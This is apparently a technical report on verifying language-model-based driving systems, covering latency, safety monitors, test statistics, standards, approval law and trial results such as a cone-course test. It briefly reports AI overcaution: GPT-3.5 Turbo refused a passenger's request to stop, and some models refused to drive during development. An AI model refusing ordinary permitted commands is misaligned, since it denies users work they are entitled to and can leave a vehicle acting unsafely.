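Checking a set of trajectories has a median latency of 79 ms, but a VLM selects the recovery manoeuvre, and one request to it takes 4.4 s with GPT-6 Astra, 4.7 s with Claude Opus 5 and 8.9 s with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. That delay may be acceptable for a car that has stopped behind a construction site, but a car beside a truck with an oncoming vehicle ahead needs a recovery manoeuvre that is already prepared.

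### Learned collision predictors

Fixed rules give the same response whenever distance and speed are the same. A learned predictor can use more information, such as a combination of positions and speeds that often precedes a crash.

*SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to check the actions proposed by a larger one. The small model estimates the probability that an action will lead to a collision. If that probability exceeds a set threshold, a rule such as emergency braking, lane keeping or a minimum distance replaces the proposed action. The small model learned from 20,000 dangerous examples, taken from the last three frames before simulated crashes, and 20,000 harmless ones.

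These examples limit what the predictor can detect. It learned what the last moments before a crash look like, when it may be too late to brake, and it learned this only from simulated crashes. The road in the experiments was a four-lane motorway without pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic. The examples could also lead to false alarms, because half of them were dangerous, whereas almost every moment of ordinary driving is harmless. Even if the predictor wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless moments, a car that consulted it ten times a second would get a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

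Wu and colleagues measure the predictor's effect on training, but not how many dangers it detects or how many false alarms it raises. In the second half of training, the average episode length was 24.9 with the language-model predictor and 24.4 with a simpler statistical one. Episodes end after a collision or after 40 s, which suggests that these averages are in seconds. If so, more than a third of the episodes still ended in a crash. The language model also proposes fewer actions as training goes on, so the experiment doesn't test it as a guard for a finished driving system.

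### Detecting violations of social rules

A car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still drive past a school bus that has stopped to let children out. School buses have caused difficulties for driverless cars (covered in a later section). Cheng and colleagues' LSRE detector is designed to detect three situations where a safe distance is not enough: an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, a construction site that changes the lanes, and a stopped school bus.

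LSRE uses a VLM only during training, to label every tenth frame as safe or unsafe. A small detector network learns to predict these labels from a compressed representation of the scene. Another component predicts how this representation will change over the next 50 frames, or five seconds, so the detector can warn before the situation becomes dangerous. On a data-centre GPU, LSRE takes 9.4 ms per decision, with a 95th percentile of 11.9 ms. That is less than 2% of the time budget for the emergency stop.

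In simulated scenes similar to its training data, LSRE recognised 94% of the dangerous frames, while GPT-5-mini, the VLM used for comparison, recognised 90%. LSRE recognised 87% when given only ten training clips of a different-looking version of each situation. Construction sites were hardest, at 77%. Its warnings came on average 2.5 s before the annotated start of the danger. In that time, a car at 50 km/h can slow to 32 km/h by braking gently at 2 m/s².

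The drawback is false alarms. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the network alone wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames. A filter that changes the classification only when the risk signal clearly crosses a threshold reduced this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds of false warnings. If each warning lasted one second, a car that braked at every warning would brake needlessly about 18 times in half an hour.

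False alarms are more frequent near the situations that LSRE looks for. Its published accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about a quarter of the safe frames in the emergency-vehicle clips. Some of these were probably early warnings, which count as errors if they come before the annotated start. But if the car brakes hard for both, the driver behind can't tell an early warning from a false one.

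Cheng and colleagues have not yet connected the detector to a fallback. With these error rates, the most suitable response would be to ease off the accelerator and have a slower model examine the scene, while a separate check that measures distances handles emergency braking. LSRE also covers only the rules it was trained on. The team gives a police officer's hand signals as an example of what such a system should interpret, but did not test them.

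### Separate safety systems in production cars

Carmakers can combine a learned driving model with a complete conventional system, as NVIDIA describes for its DRIVE AV software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands does most of the driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and limits what the network can do.

A conventional system of this kind can detect and track objects, check distances and plan its own emergency manoeuvre, so it can catch unsafe trajectories that a single threshold is too crude to detect. Because it works differently from the neural network, it is less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment. It can still miss what the network misses if both depend on a camera blinded by the sun, and, like other monitors, it does not account for social rules. As with the simpler monitors, a false alarm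 can make the car brake when the driver behind sees no reason for it.

Two systems that can both drive will sometimes issue conflicting commands, so the developer must decide in advance which takes priority. If the network can override the safety system, the result may be a collision like the one with the animals in the RSS test. If the safety system always takes priority, the car will act on every error that system makes. An engineer assessing such a vehicle should ask how often the safety system intervenes per thousand kilometres, how many of those interventions were necessary, and how often it failed to act before a collision or driver takeover.

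## Verifying a learned driver in complex traffic

A team that has fitted timers, monitors and a fallback still has to show that the whole car drives safely. Nobody can do this by inspecting billions of parameters, so most of the evidence comes from tests. How much that evidence proves depends on which situations the team tests, how many independent trials it runs, and how closely the simulator matches reality.

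### From operating conditions to monitoring

Verification starts with the operational design domain, a description of where and when the system may drive. In the draft UN rules on automated driving, as Sidley summarises them, it covers geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A team can exclude some manoeuvres from the domain before any test. The overtaking car in the earlier example needs a clear gap of 783 m, but its sensors reach only 250 m, so a team that relies on those sensors has to exclude such overtakes, however good the model is.

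Next, the team lists the hazards. Late decisions need several entries, because pulling out, aborting and making an emergency stop have different time budgets and fallbacks. A decision that arrives on time but is based on an old image needs its own entry.

The team then turns the hazards into scenarios. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval law for driverless vehicles, distinguishes three groups of scenarios. The examples here apply them to an overtake.

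| Group | Traffic example | Timing example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: foreseeable, non-critical situations | An oncoming car is visible in good time | The model answers in its usual time |
| Critical: rare conditions or limits of the system | Low sun hides an oncoming car from the camera | A confusing scene leads to a very long answer |
| Failure: a component stops working | The front camera fails during the pass | The graphics processor stops and no answer arrives |

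Tests take place in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads, and Spence compares the three in a presentation for the International Telecommunication Union. In simulation and on a track, testers know where every object is, so they can check the car's detections against the truth. Track tests also include real vehicle motion, which simulation replaces with a mathematical model. Public roads offer the most variety, but testers there have little exact reference data and rely partly on takeovers and their own notes.

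In simulation, the team can test late decisions by injecting delays that would be dangerous in a real car. On the track, it can measure the time from when a dummy pedestrian appears to full braking, with the final computer under its normal load. In road tests, it can then measure how long the model takes to respond in real traffic. If the slowest responses on the road take longer than the slowest in simulation, the team has to repeat the simulated tests with the latencies measured on the road.

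Crashes are too rare to give early warning after release, so manufacturers also track near misses and other precursors. A European Commission paper, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, tested such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and time to collision did so 83.2% of the time. For a language model, useful additions would be the share of late answers, the age of each decision when the car carries it out, and the number of fallbacks per thousand kilometres.

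### Covering scenarios and finding rare failures

Suppose a team simulates an overtake, varying the speeds of the three vehicles, the length of the truck, the distance to the oncoming car, the grip of the road, the light and the model's latency. Five values for each of these eight variables give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At 12.6 s per overtake, that is 57 days of simulated driving.

A few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of variable values. They would probably reveal a failure that occurs whenever the road is wet and the car is fast, but they could easily miss one that requires a long truck, a fast oncoming car and a slow answer from the model together. Even testing every combination covers only the listed variables and leaves out unlisted events, such as a mattress falling off the truck. A report of "95% scenario coverage" therefore means little without the list of variables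 and values.

To find failures faster, a search program can run a scenario, measure the smallest gap between the vehicles, and change the scenario's variables to make that gap smaller. Repeating this leads towards crashes that random tests might take months to produce. The crashes show engineers what to fix, but their number doesn't indicate how often the car would crash on the road, because the program selects dangerous cases.

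Importance sampling corrects for such a selection if the team chooses the test scenarios with known probabilities. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ I_i × f(x_i)/g(x_i)

N is the number of runs, and I_i is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. f(x_i) is the probability of scenario x_i on real roads, and g(x_i) is its probability in the test.

Suppose an oncoming car emerges from a hidden dip in one of every 1,000 real overtakes, and the team includes this event in half of its 10,000 test runs. Each run with the event gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of those runs end in a crash and no other runs do, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one crash in 100,000 overtakes. Ordinary random sampling would need about a million runs to produce ten such crashes.

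The estimated crash rate is proportional to the assumed frequency of hidden cars. If hidden cars actually appear in one overtake in 100, the crash rate is ten times the estimate. Teams rarely know accurately how often unusual events occur, and those are the events they want a language model to handle.

### Checking the simulator against reality

Simulated evidence is useful only if the simulator resembles real traffic in the respects that matter. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible, and allow authorities to demand demonstrations or further tests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has separate technical guidance on assessing virtual testing tools.

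A basic check of the simulator is to perform the same manoeuvre in it and on a track, with tolerances set beforehand. Comparing only the outcome is not enough, because errors can cancel. Suppose the real car brakes at 8 m/s² and the simulated one at 9 m/s², but the simulator also adds 0.1 s too much latency. At 50 km/h, both cars need almost the same distance to stop. At 100 km/h, the simulated car stops about 2.6 m too early. The team should therefore compare detection, decision time and vehicle motion separately, at several speeds.

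As described earlier, tests of decision time should keep the simulated world moving while the model computes and use latencies measured on the vehicle's own computer. Simulated images can also affect timing, because a model that writes out its reasoning may produce a shorter or longer answer for a computer-generated street than for a real one. Testers can check for this by recreating recorded drives in the simulator, giving the model both versions, and comparing the plans and the number of tokens.

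These checks justify trusting the simulator only in conditions similar to those compared. Track tests of moderate braking, for example, are weak evidence that simulated crashes on a wet bend at night are realistic. Near misses from road tests can provide some of the missing evidence, since the team can rebuild each one in the simulator and see whether the simulated car also comes close to a crash. If the real and simulated cars have the same overall failure rate but fail in different scenes, the simulator is a poor guide to what needs fixing.

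### How many clean runs are enough

The earlier calculation for late plans also applies to crashes and other failures. After n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure probability still compatible with the test at 95% confidence is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is slightly too high when n is small.

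As noted earlier, ten runs without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate as high as 26%. The approximation gives 30%, and Qiu and Schotten report a two-sided interval of 72.2% to 100% for the collision-free rate. By any of these methods, a car that crashes in one run out of four could plausibly pass. Ten runs without a crash can show that a system works at all, but they provide almost no evidence that it is safe.

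Showing that a learned driver fails at most once in 100,000 overtakes takes about 300,000 overtakes without a failure. If one overtake fails, the total rises to about 474,000, and if two fail, to about 630,000. At 12.6 s each, 300,000 overtakes take 1,050 hours of simulated time, which 100 computers running in real time could finish in less than half a day.

It is harder to make test runs independent than to run many of them. If the 300,000 runs consist of 3,000 road scenes with 100 small variations each, the variations of one scene may nearly all succeed or fail together. Then the test provides little more evidence than 3,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000, which is 100 times the target. Adding more variations of the same scenes would not lower this bound.

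*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far automated cars must drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Measured against the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, showing this with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

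The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as the typical human driver would have three deaths in that distance on average, and so only a 5% chance of passing. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20%.

Road testing before release therefore cannot prove that a new system causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Developers have to combine simulation, track tests, analysis of the design, and data on less severe crashes, which occur far more often. This approach is more practical but adds assumptions, above all that fewer minor crashes also mean fewer deaths. Later sections report the measured crash rates of large fleets.

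### What an update does to earlier evidence

The formula assumes the failure probability stays the same in every trial. A software update can change that probability, so runs without failures by the old version do not automatically count for the new one.

An engineer can express the risk as

p_new ≤ p_old + q

where q is the probability that the new version fails in a situation that the old version would have handled. Suppose the old version completed 300,000 overtakes without a failure, and the team repeats 10,000 of them with the new version, again without a failure. The old result limits p_old to 1 in 100,000, but the new one limits q only to 3 in 10,000. The combined bound is about 31 times as high as before.

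After an update, the team can rerun all 300,000 overtakes in simulation. Repeating them on the road would take years, so teams that rely on road tests try to show that an update affects only part of the system. That argument works for a corrected speed limit in a map, but it is weak for a retrained neural network, where changing some parameters can affect the response to almost any scene. Changes meant only to save time, such as FlashDrive's reuse of work on earlier frames, also need tests.

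A model that runs on an outside company's servers is also harder to verify, because the company may replace it or change its response time without the carmaker's knowledge. The carmaker should require a fixed model version in its contract and reject answers from any other version.

UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), guidance from the UN vehicle forum, recommends that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. Deciding what counts as significant is difficult. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating the manufacturer's processes for data, training, testing and change control, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. This would allow faster corrections, but regulators would depend more on the manufacturer's judgement that an update is harmless.

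### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every case that fits the stated assumptions, whereas testing without a failure can still leave a small probability of one. It works well for a small checker that examines the model's commands before they reach the brakes.

Take a checker that runs once per control tick of length Δ. The model may request any acceleration up to a. The checker allows the request only if the distance d to a stationary obstacle satisfies

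d ≥ v·Δ + ½·a·Δ² + (v + a·Δ)²/(2b)

and otherwise brakes at b until the car stops. The proof shows that d never falls below v²/(2b), the distance the car needs to stop.

1. At the start, the car has enough room to stop, so the property holds.
2. If the checker allows a request, the car travels at most v·Δ + ½·a·Δ² during the tick and ends it no faster than v + a·Δ. The condition leaves enough distance to stop from that speed.
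3. If the checker brakes, each metre travelled reduces both the remaining distance and the distance needed by one metre, so the car still has enough room.

The property therefore holds at every tick, and the car never hits the obstacle. With a 50 ms tick, a = 2 m/s² and b = 8 m/s², the checker intervenes 12.9 m from the obstacle for a car at 50 km/h. The proof covers every permitted acceleration, so it holds for a model of any size, whatever the model outputs.

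The proof also depends on every assumption. The checker has to receive the correct distance and speed, run at every tick and get the full braking force immediately. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at roughly 30 km/h, even though the proof contains no error. Testing then has to establish whether the assumptions hold on real roads.

A program can also check the format of a model's decision, as it does with Qiu and Schotten's forecasts. But a correctly formatted condition may not be sensible. For example, their format accepts the condition "a gap of at least 0 m", which protects nobody.

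Proofs about the neural network itself are much harder. For small networks, researchers can prove properties such as "changing each pixel by less than a set amount does not change the output". The work grows steeply with network size, and a model with billions of parameters that writes text of varying length is far more complex. There is no known proof that such a model judges traffic well.

Faster proof tools would not fully solve the problem of verification, because someone first has to specify what the model should do. One formula can define a safe distance, but nobody has a complete definition of how to recognise when a driver waving from a broken-down van wants the car to pass. Engineers therefore have to test whether the model interprets the wave correctly, even though they can prove that the car keeps a safe distance from the van.

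### What the safety standards require

Four documents divide up the safety work for a learned driver. The last column applies each to a model that may answer late.

| Document | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | A failed graphics processor stops the model |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, from limits of the design or foreseeable misuse | The model works as designed but takes 3 s at a complicated junction |
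| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, from requirements and data to monitoring in use | The training data contained too few complicated junctions |
| UL 4600 | A complete safety case for an autonomous product | The manufacturer explains and monitors all three problems |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs, and how well people could control it. The rating determines how strict the development and testing must be. The standard fits a timer or a brake controller well because engineers can state exactly what these parts should do and recognise any deviation as a fault.

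A language model can cause harm without malfunctioning, so ISO 21448 matters more for its latency than a standard that covers only malfunctions. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for conditions in which the intended design is inadequate and to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations. EU law makes the same distinction between "functional safety" and "operational safety". A team has to analyse both, because a late answer has the same effect on the road whether the processor failed or the model generated too much text.

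ISO/PAS 8800 adds topics specific to AI, including "value alignment", meaning that the system behaves in line with human values and its intended purpose. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that the document gives this only a few short sections. Its suggested methods include adversarial testing, written instructions about values and training with human feedback. Carmakers that buy a general-purpose model can rarely influence its training, so they rely mainly on choosing, instructing and monitoring it.

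UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address but sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires an independent assessment and indicators that show after release whether the safety case still holds. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring Level 3 systems, in which a person must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their operating domain. The BSI standard exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published.

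None of these documents sets a maximum response time for the model, such as 200 ms, so the manufacturer has to justify its own time budgets.

### A safety case for a driver that varies

The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed an approval process for low-speed automated vehicles in which the safety case includes safety analysis, test results and evidence of safety management. The case must also explain why the evidence as a whole is sufficient. The manufacturer would submit one case for the vehicle, and the operator would submit another for its use in a particular place.

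Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, drafted part of such an argument for Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken requests into vehicle commands. In one branch, they argue that the language model will not delay steering by taking too long, and in the other, that it will not delay steering by misjudging what the driver wants. They then tested four models with 30 spoken commands each.

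| Model | Average response time | Slowest response | Agreement with a keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105.1 s | 63% |

The times include speech recognition except where noted in the table. Newer models may be faster. With only 30 responses per model, up to about 10% of later responses could take longer than the slowest one measured, at 95% confidence.

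The agreement column does not measure correctness. For "Please speed up", all four models agreed with the keyword rule, which chose a lane change to the left. Some errors were clear. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the request "Stop here please". After a request to slow down and move to the right lane, speech recognition gave Claude an empty text, and the system issued a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues conclude that both branches of their argument remain incomplete. They used 30 commands per model to show that such failures can happen and did not aim to measure how often they occur.

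A manufacturer can make a stronger argument by claiming that the car starts a safe fallback if the model has not answered by the deadline, rather than that the model always answers within two seconds. Engineers can verify the timer, delay or delete answers at every stage of a manoeuvre, and check what the car does. They also have to show that the fallback is safe when used as often as answers arrive late in heavy traffic.

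A model whose outputs differ between runs needs repeated tests of the same scene. Many language models choose tokens partly at random. Fixing the random seed makes a test easier to repeat, but small differences in the images or in the order of calculations can still change the answer. If a model makes a dangerous choice in 5% of runs of a scene, a single test misses the problem 95% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

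The safety case for overtaking could therefore contain claims like these.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The car pulls out only if the measured gap is long enough | Proof of the gap check, track tests of the sensors | The sensors miss an oncoming car |
| A late answer never delays an abort | Tests that withhold answers at every stage | The fast system waits for the model in any run |
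| Every plan that passes the check is safe to follow | Repeated runs of each scenario, with different answers | One dangerous plan passes |
| Late answers are as rare as the tests assumed | Latency records from road tests and after release | More late answers in dense traffic |

Under the third claim, the model's answers can vary as long as the check stops the dangerous ones. Much of what must be proven is then about the check and its sensors rather than the model.

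After a crash, investigators need to know what the model received and when. The records should include the capture time of each image, the arrival time of the answer, the model version, the random settings and any fallback. Without these, engineers may be unable to reproduce the decision. Japan raised this concern at a UN working group in October 2026 about systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. In its paper, Japan wrote that the decisions of these systems are hard to understand and reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find, and it proposed considering specific requirements for them.

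### Approval rules in December 2026

The UN vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, each written for a different international agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common basis that countries can build into their own law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30, 2026. It counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

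Both sets of rules rely on the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring as well as the safety case, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of official session reports. The draft's requirements for driving are general, for example that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", and they set no maximum time for a decision. Manufacturers must also record safety-related data and report relevant incidents to the authorities. Draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) covers how to structure the safety case, how to judge a simulator and which critical events to report.

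This approach suits new technology, since a fixed latency limit would be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others. It also leaves much to each authority's judgement. A British paper from September 2026 identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that the text gives no specific method for assessing. A workshop of national experts began discussing practical questions in October. The UNECE working group expects to draft amendments by January 2028 and finish them by January 2029.

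A 2022 EU regulation sets binding approval rules for driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between two points, and in automated parking facilities. It defines steering and emergency braking as "operational" functions that work within milliseconds, and overtaking and choosing a gap as "tactical" functions that take seconds. These definitions match the division between fast and slow models but set no deadline for either.

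The manufacturer must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The law defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. An amendment in March 2026 removed the limit on the number of vehicles for automated parking (Connected Automated Driving, *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, 2026). A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 171, covers systems that assist a driver who stays responsible.

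The US federal government does not approve automated driving systems before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and many rules on automated cars come from individual states. The United States helped write the global regulation and now has to consider whether to adopt it. If it decides not to, it has to tell the UN forum why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley's lawyers wrote before the vote that the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

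In July 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began updating its voluntary guidance. The update may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and the comment period runs until July 31, 2027. Because the guidance is voluntary, a manufacturer can sell a car with a language model in its decision loop without first submitting a safety case to a federal authority, although NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

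The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an authorisation system for Great Britain. In 2025 the government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act requires the government to issue safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It sets no numerical limit on decision time, so a developer would have to show that the car's delays do not make it less safe than such a driver.

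China's industry ministry is speeding up work on mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The standards will build on the global regulation but contain more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). They could include explicit limits on response time. A developer that plans to sell the same system in China and Europe should therefore keep the raw latency records from every test, so that it can check them against any limit set later.

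## Failure rates in simulation and controlled trials

The tests of general-purpose language models in this section have far fewer runs than the 300,000 clean overtakes calculated earlier. The largest simulated tests have about a hundred runs per setting, and the only test with a real car had one trial per model.

### A Toyota on a cone course

In September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues let four general-purpose models drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course for DrivingBench. Cones in an empty parking lot marked a lane with one left turn, two right turns and a parking zone at the end. A person would finish the course in well under a minute. The models requested camera images and sent driving commands. Each command set a direction, a steering percentage, a speed of up to 3.5 m/s (12.6 km/h) and a duration of 5 to 60 s. A safety driver braked whenever the car left the course or was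 about to hit something.

Each model had up to three attempts within one conversation, and after each failure the operator asked it to reflect on what went wrong. Some models refused to drive during development, depending on how the team presented the task, but every model drove in the recorded attempts.

| Model | Progress in each attempt | Median time before a motion command | Commands sent before the last one expired |
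|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s | 4 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s | 0 of 12 |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s | 1 of 6 |

One of the 11 attempts succeeded. Astra reached the parking zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. The safety driver ended the other ten attempts by braking, and the car never hit anything.

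Progress is the furthest point the car reached while it stayed within 4 m of the middle of the lane. The choice of 4 m matters for one result, Astra's first attempt, in which the car swung up to 5.4 m wide before recovering. With a 3 m limit, its progress would have been 17% instead of 49%.

Each model had only one independent trial, because later attempts built on what the model had seen earlier in the conversation. At 95% confidence, one failed trial is compatible with a model finishing the course in up to 95% of trials, and Astra's one success is compatible with a completion rate as low as 5%. Each model also ran in its own agent software, which adds instructions and delays, so the results apply to the combination of model and software.

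### Perception, planning, latency and steering

Eight of the ten failures happened at the first turn, where the models placed the lane on the wrong side of a diagonal line of cones. Sol, for example, treated a cone's colour as a sign of which edge of the lane it marked. A faster model that made the same error would still have left the course.

The two failed attempts that got furthest, Astra's first and Fable's third, ended at a right turn halfway round. Both models had read the lane roughly correctly but planned the turn badly. Astra straightened the wheel and sped up too early, and Fable steered at only 30%.

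Latency contributed to several failures, although the team does not count them separately. When one of Astra's commands took effect, the car had typically driven about 4 m since the camera took the last image the model had seen. Grok sent the last command of its second attempt 17 s after its last image, by which time the car had rolled 7.4 m.

Fable's pauses were so long that its commands usually expired before it sent the next one, so the car stopped and waited. In its second attempt, the car was moving only 15% of the time. One command relied on an image that was 55 s old, but the car had moved just 2.1 m since it was taken.

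Stopping the car while the model reasoned made steering harder, because the steering motor turned the wheel only while the car was rolling. The wheel took 4.0 s to get most of the way to a new angle from a standstill, compared with 1.9 s on the move. The car's turning radius was also at least about 16 m at the wheel angles it usually reached, so a late correction near a kerb could not work. Fable's right turn failed from three of these causes together. The steering command was weak, the model sent it 20 s after its last image, and the car needed a lot of room to turn.

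Because the causes of failure overlap, nobody can say what share of the failures a faster model would have prevented. Response speed did not predict how far a model got. Sol responded almost as quickly as Astra but made the least progress, while Fable was the slowest and got the second farthest.

Astra's successful attempt did not depend on faster answers either. It slowed the car to suit its latency, requesting speeds of 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, down from 0.7 to 1.5 m/s, and looked at the camera 33 times instead of 13. Grok also diagnosed its problem correctly, writing that it should replace each command several seconds before the command ran out, but it let every command expire in the next attempt. A model's accurate explanation of a mistake is therefore weak evidence that the model will stop making it.

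A car in traffic cannot drive slowly enough to wait for the model. Even the shortest median time, 4.9 s, is longer than every time budget calculated earlier, including the 3.7 s for a comfortable stop behind a distant queue. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 68 m in 4.9 s and 308 m in Fable's 22.2 s.

### Clean records from very slow driving

Simulated motorways are an easier test, since the model only has to choose speeds and lane changes while ordinary software does the steering. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) tested two models small enough to run on a single graphics card in highway-env, the simulator also used for DiLu. At each step the model received the car's speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes, then picked one of five actions. For comparison, the team trained a small neural network by trial and error, without a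 language model.

The table gives the share of 100 runs without a collision and the average speed.

| Road | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B | Network without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 87%, 80 km/h | 91%, 75 km/h | 89%, 96 km/h |
| Simplified motorway | 72%, 81 km/h | 94%, 74 km/h | 79%, 95 km/h |
| Merging | 31%, 92 km/h | 75%, 77 km/h | 73%, 99 km/h |

Gemma3 got its 94%, apparently the best result, while driving close to 72 km/h, the bottom of the speed range used for scoring, and never changing lanes. The prompt had asked for about 108 km/h when safe. Anvar and colleagues point out that faster vehicles overtake a slow car and pull away, which leaves less traffic around it to collide with. On a real motorway, faster traffic would keep arriving from behind and have to brake or change lanes.

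Qwen3 drove fastest in the merging test and crashed in 69 of 100 runs. The input may be partly to blame, because its four numbers leave out much of the information a driver needs when merging, such as turn signals. Small differences in the table mean little, because with 100 runs an observed 94% is compatible with a true rate from 87% to 98%.

The team also used the language models as offline teachers, which scored the network's actions during training but were not part of the finished driver. With Gemma3 as the teacher, 84 to 100% of runs were collision-free, depending on the road and the training method, but average speeds were only 79 to 89 km/h. With Qwen3 and the same prompt, 46 to 96% of runs were collision-free. A fast network can therefore learn excessive caution or recklessness from the language model that scores its training.

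### Fine-tuning a model to drive a truck

Training a language model on driving decisions can sharply raise its success rate. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo's truck division, *Fine Tuning a Large Language Model for Tactical Decision Making*, Zhao and Wang (2025) simulated a 16 m truck on a three-lane motorway. A large DeepSeek model drove 50 trips and supplied 5,000 example decisions. Three smaller models learned from these to choose the truck's cruising speed, its time gap to the vehicle ahead and its lane changes. A trip succeeded if the truck covered about 4.7 km without colliding or leaving the road.

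| Model | Up to three other vehicles, before and after training | Up to seven other vehicles, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 88%, then 100% | 66%, then 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 97%, then 100% | 90%, then 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 2%, then 66% | 48%, then 42% |

Zhao and Wang do not state how many trips each percentage covers, so the 100% results have no known margin of error. If there were 100 trips per setting, a failure rate of up to 3%, or about one failure every 160 km, would still be compatible with recording no failures.

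They credit much of the success to the truck's low-level controller, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead whatever the model decides. The controller can explain why success rates are high in general, but not why they rose after training, unless it also changed between the tests.

Some failures before training were basic errors. The DeepSeek model ordered a lane change to the right when the truck was already in the rightmost lane, and the truck left the road. Llama sometimes wrote an explanation so long and repetitive that it hit the token limit without producing a valid decision, and in a moving truck that answer would also have been late. Training removed these invalid answers.

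Training also lowered most models' scores on general tests of knowledge and common sense, by about 16% in the worst case. Such a loss would matter most in unusual scenes, which the simulated motorway did not include.

### Different models and languages, different decisions

A test result may not carry over to another model, or even to the same model with a translated prompt. *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Bao, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 on written traffic situations in English, Chinese and French. The situations covered four kinds of scene, with 1,500 variations of each. For each variation, the model chose an aggressive, neutral or conservative action.

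When merging onto a motorway, GPT-4o chose to wait far more often than the other two models. French prompts raised the probability of forcing a way in by about 14 percentage points compared with English, and Chinese prompts by about 11. Translating the prompts back into English showed almost no change in meaning, so mistranslation probably doesn't explain the difference. For a second scene, in which the car must decide whether to let another vehicle merge, the paper's text and its results table contradict each other on the effect of Chinese prompts.

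The passenger's urgency affected the models' decisions more than the language did. The models chose to force a merge more often when the passenger was late for work or needed a hospital. All three made more cautious choices around cyclists and pedestrians. At a crosswalk, they almost always chose to approach slowly and watch what the pedestrian did, regardless of the language.

None of these choices is a failure in itself, and the test involved no moving car. They still matter for verification, because a carmaker that tests with English prompts but sells the car with French ones has not tested the system it sells. One remedy is to keep the driving prompt in a single language and translate only what the passenger says. Bao and colleagues recommend a fixed safety layer that determines which actions are permissible, so that the model's tendencies affect only the choice among safe ones.

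### Spoken commands

Spoken commands also add delay and error. In the June 2026 voice-command tests by Feakins and colleagues, the slowest response took 4.5 to 105 s, depending on the model. Turning speech into text took 1.2 to 1.6 s on average, which by itself exceeds the time budgets for an emergency stop and for aborting an overtake. The team gave up on testing the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it was too slow.

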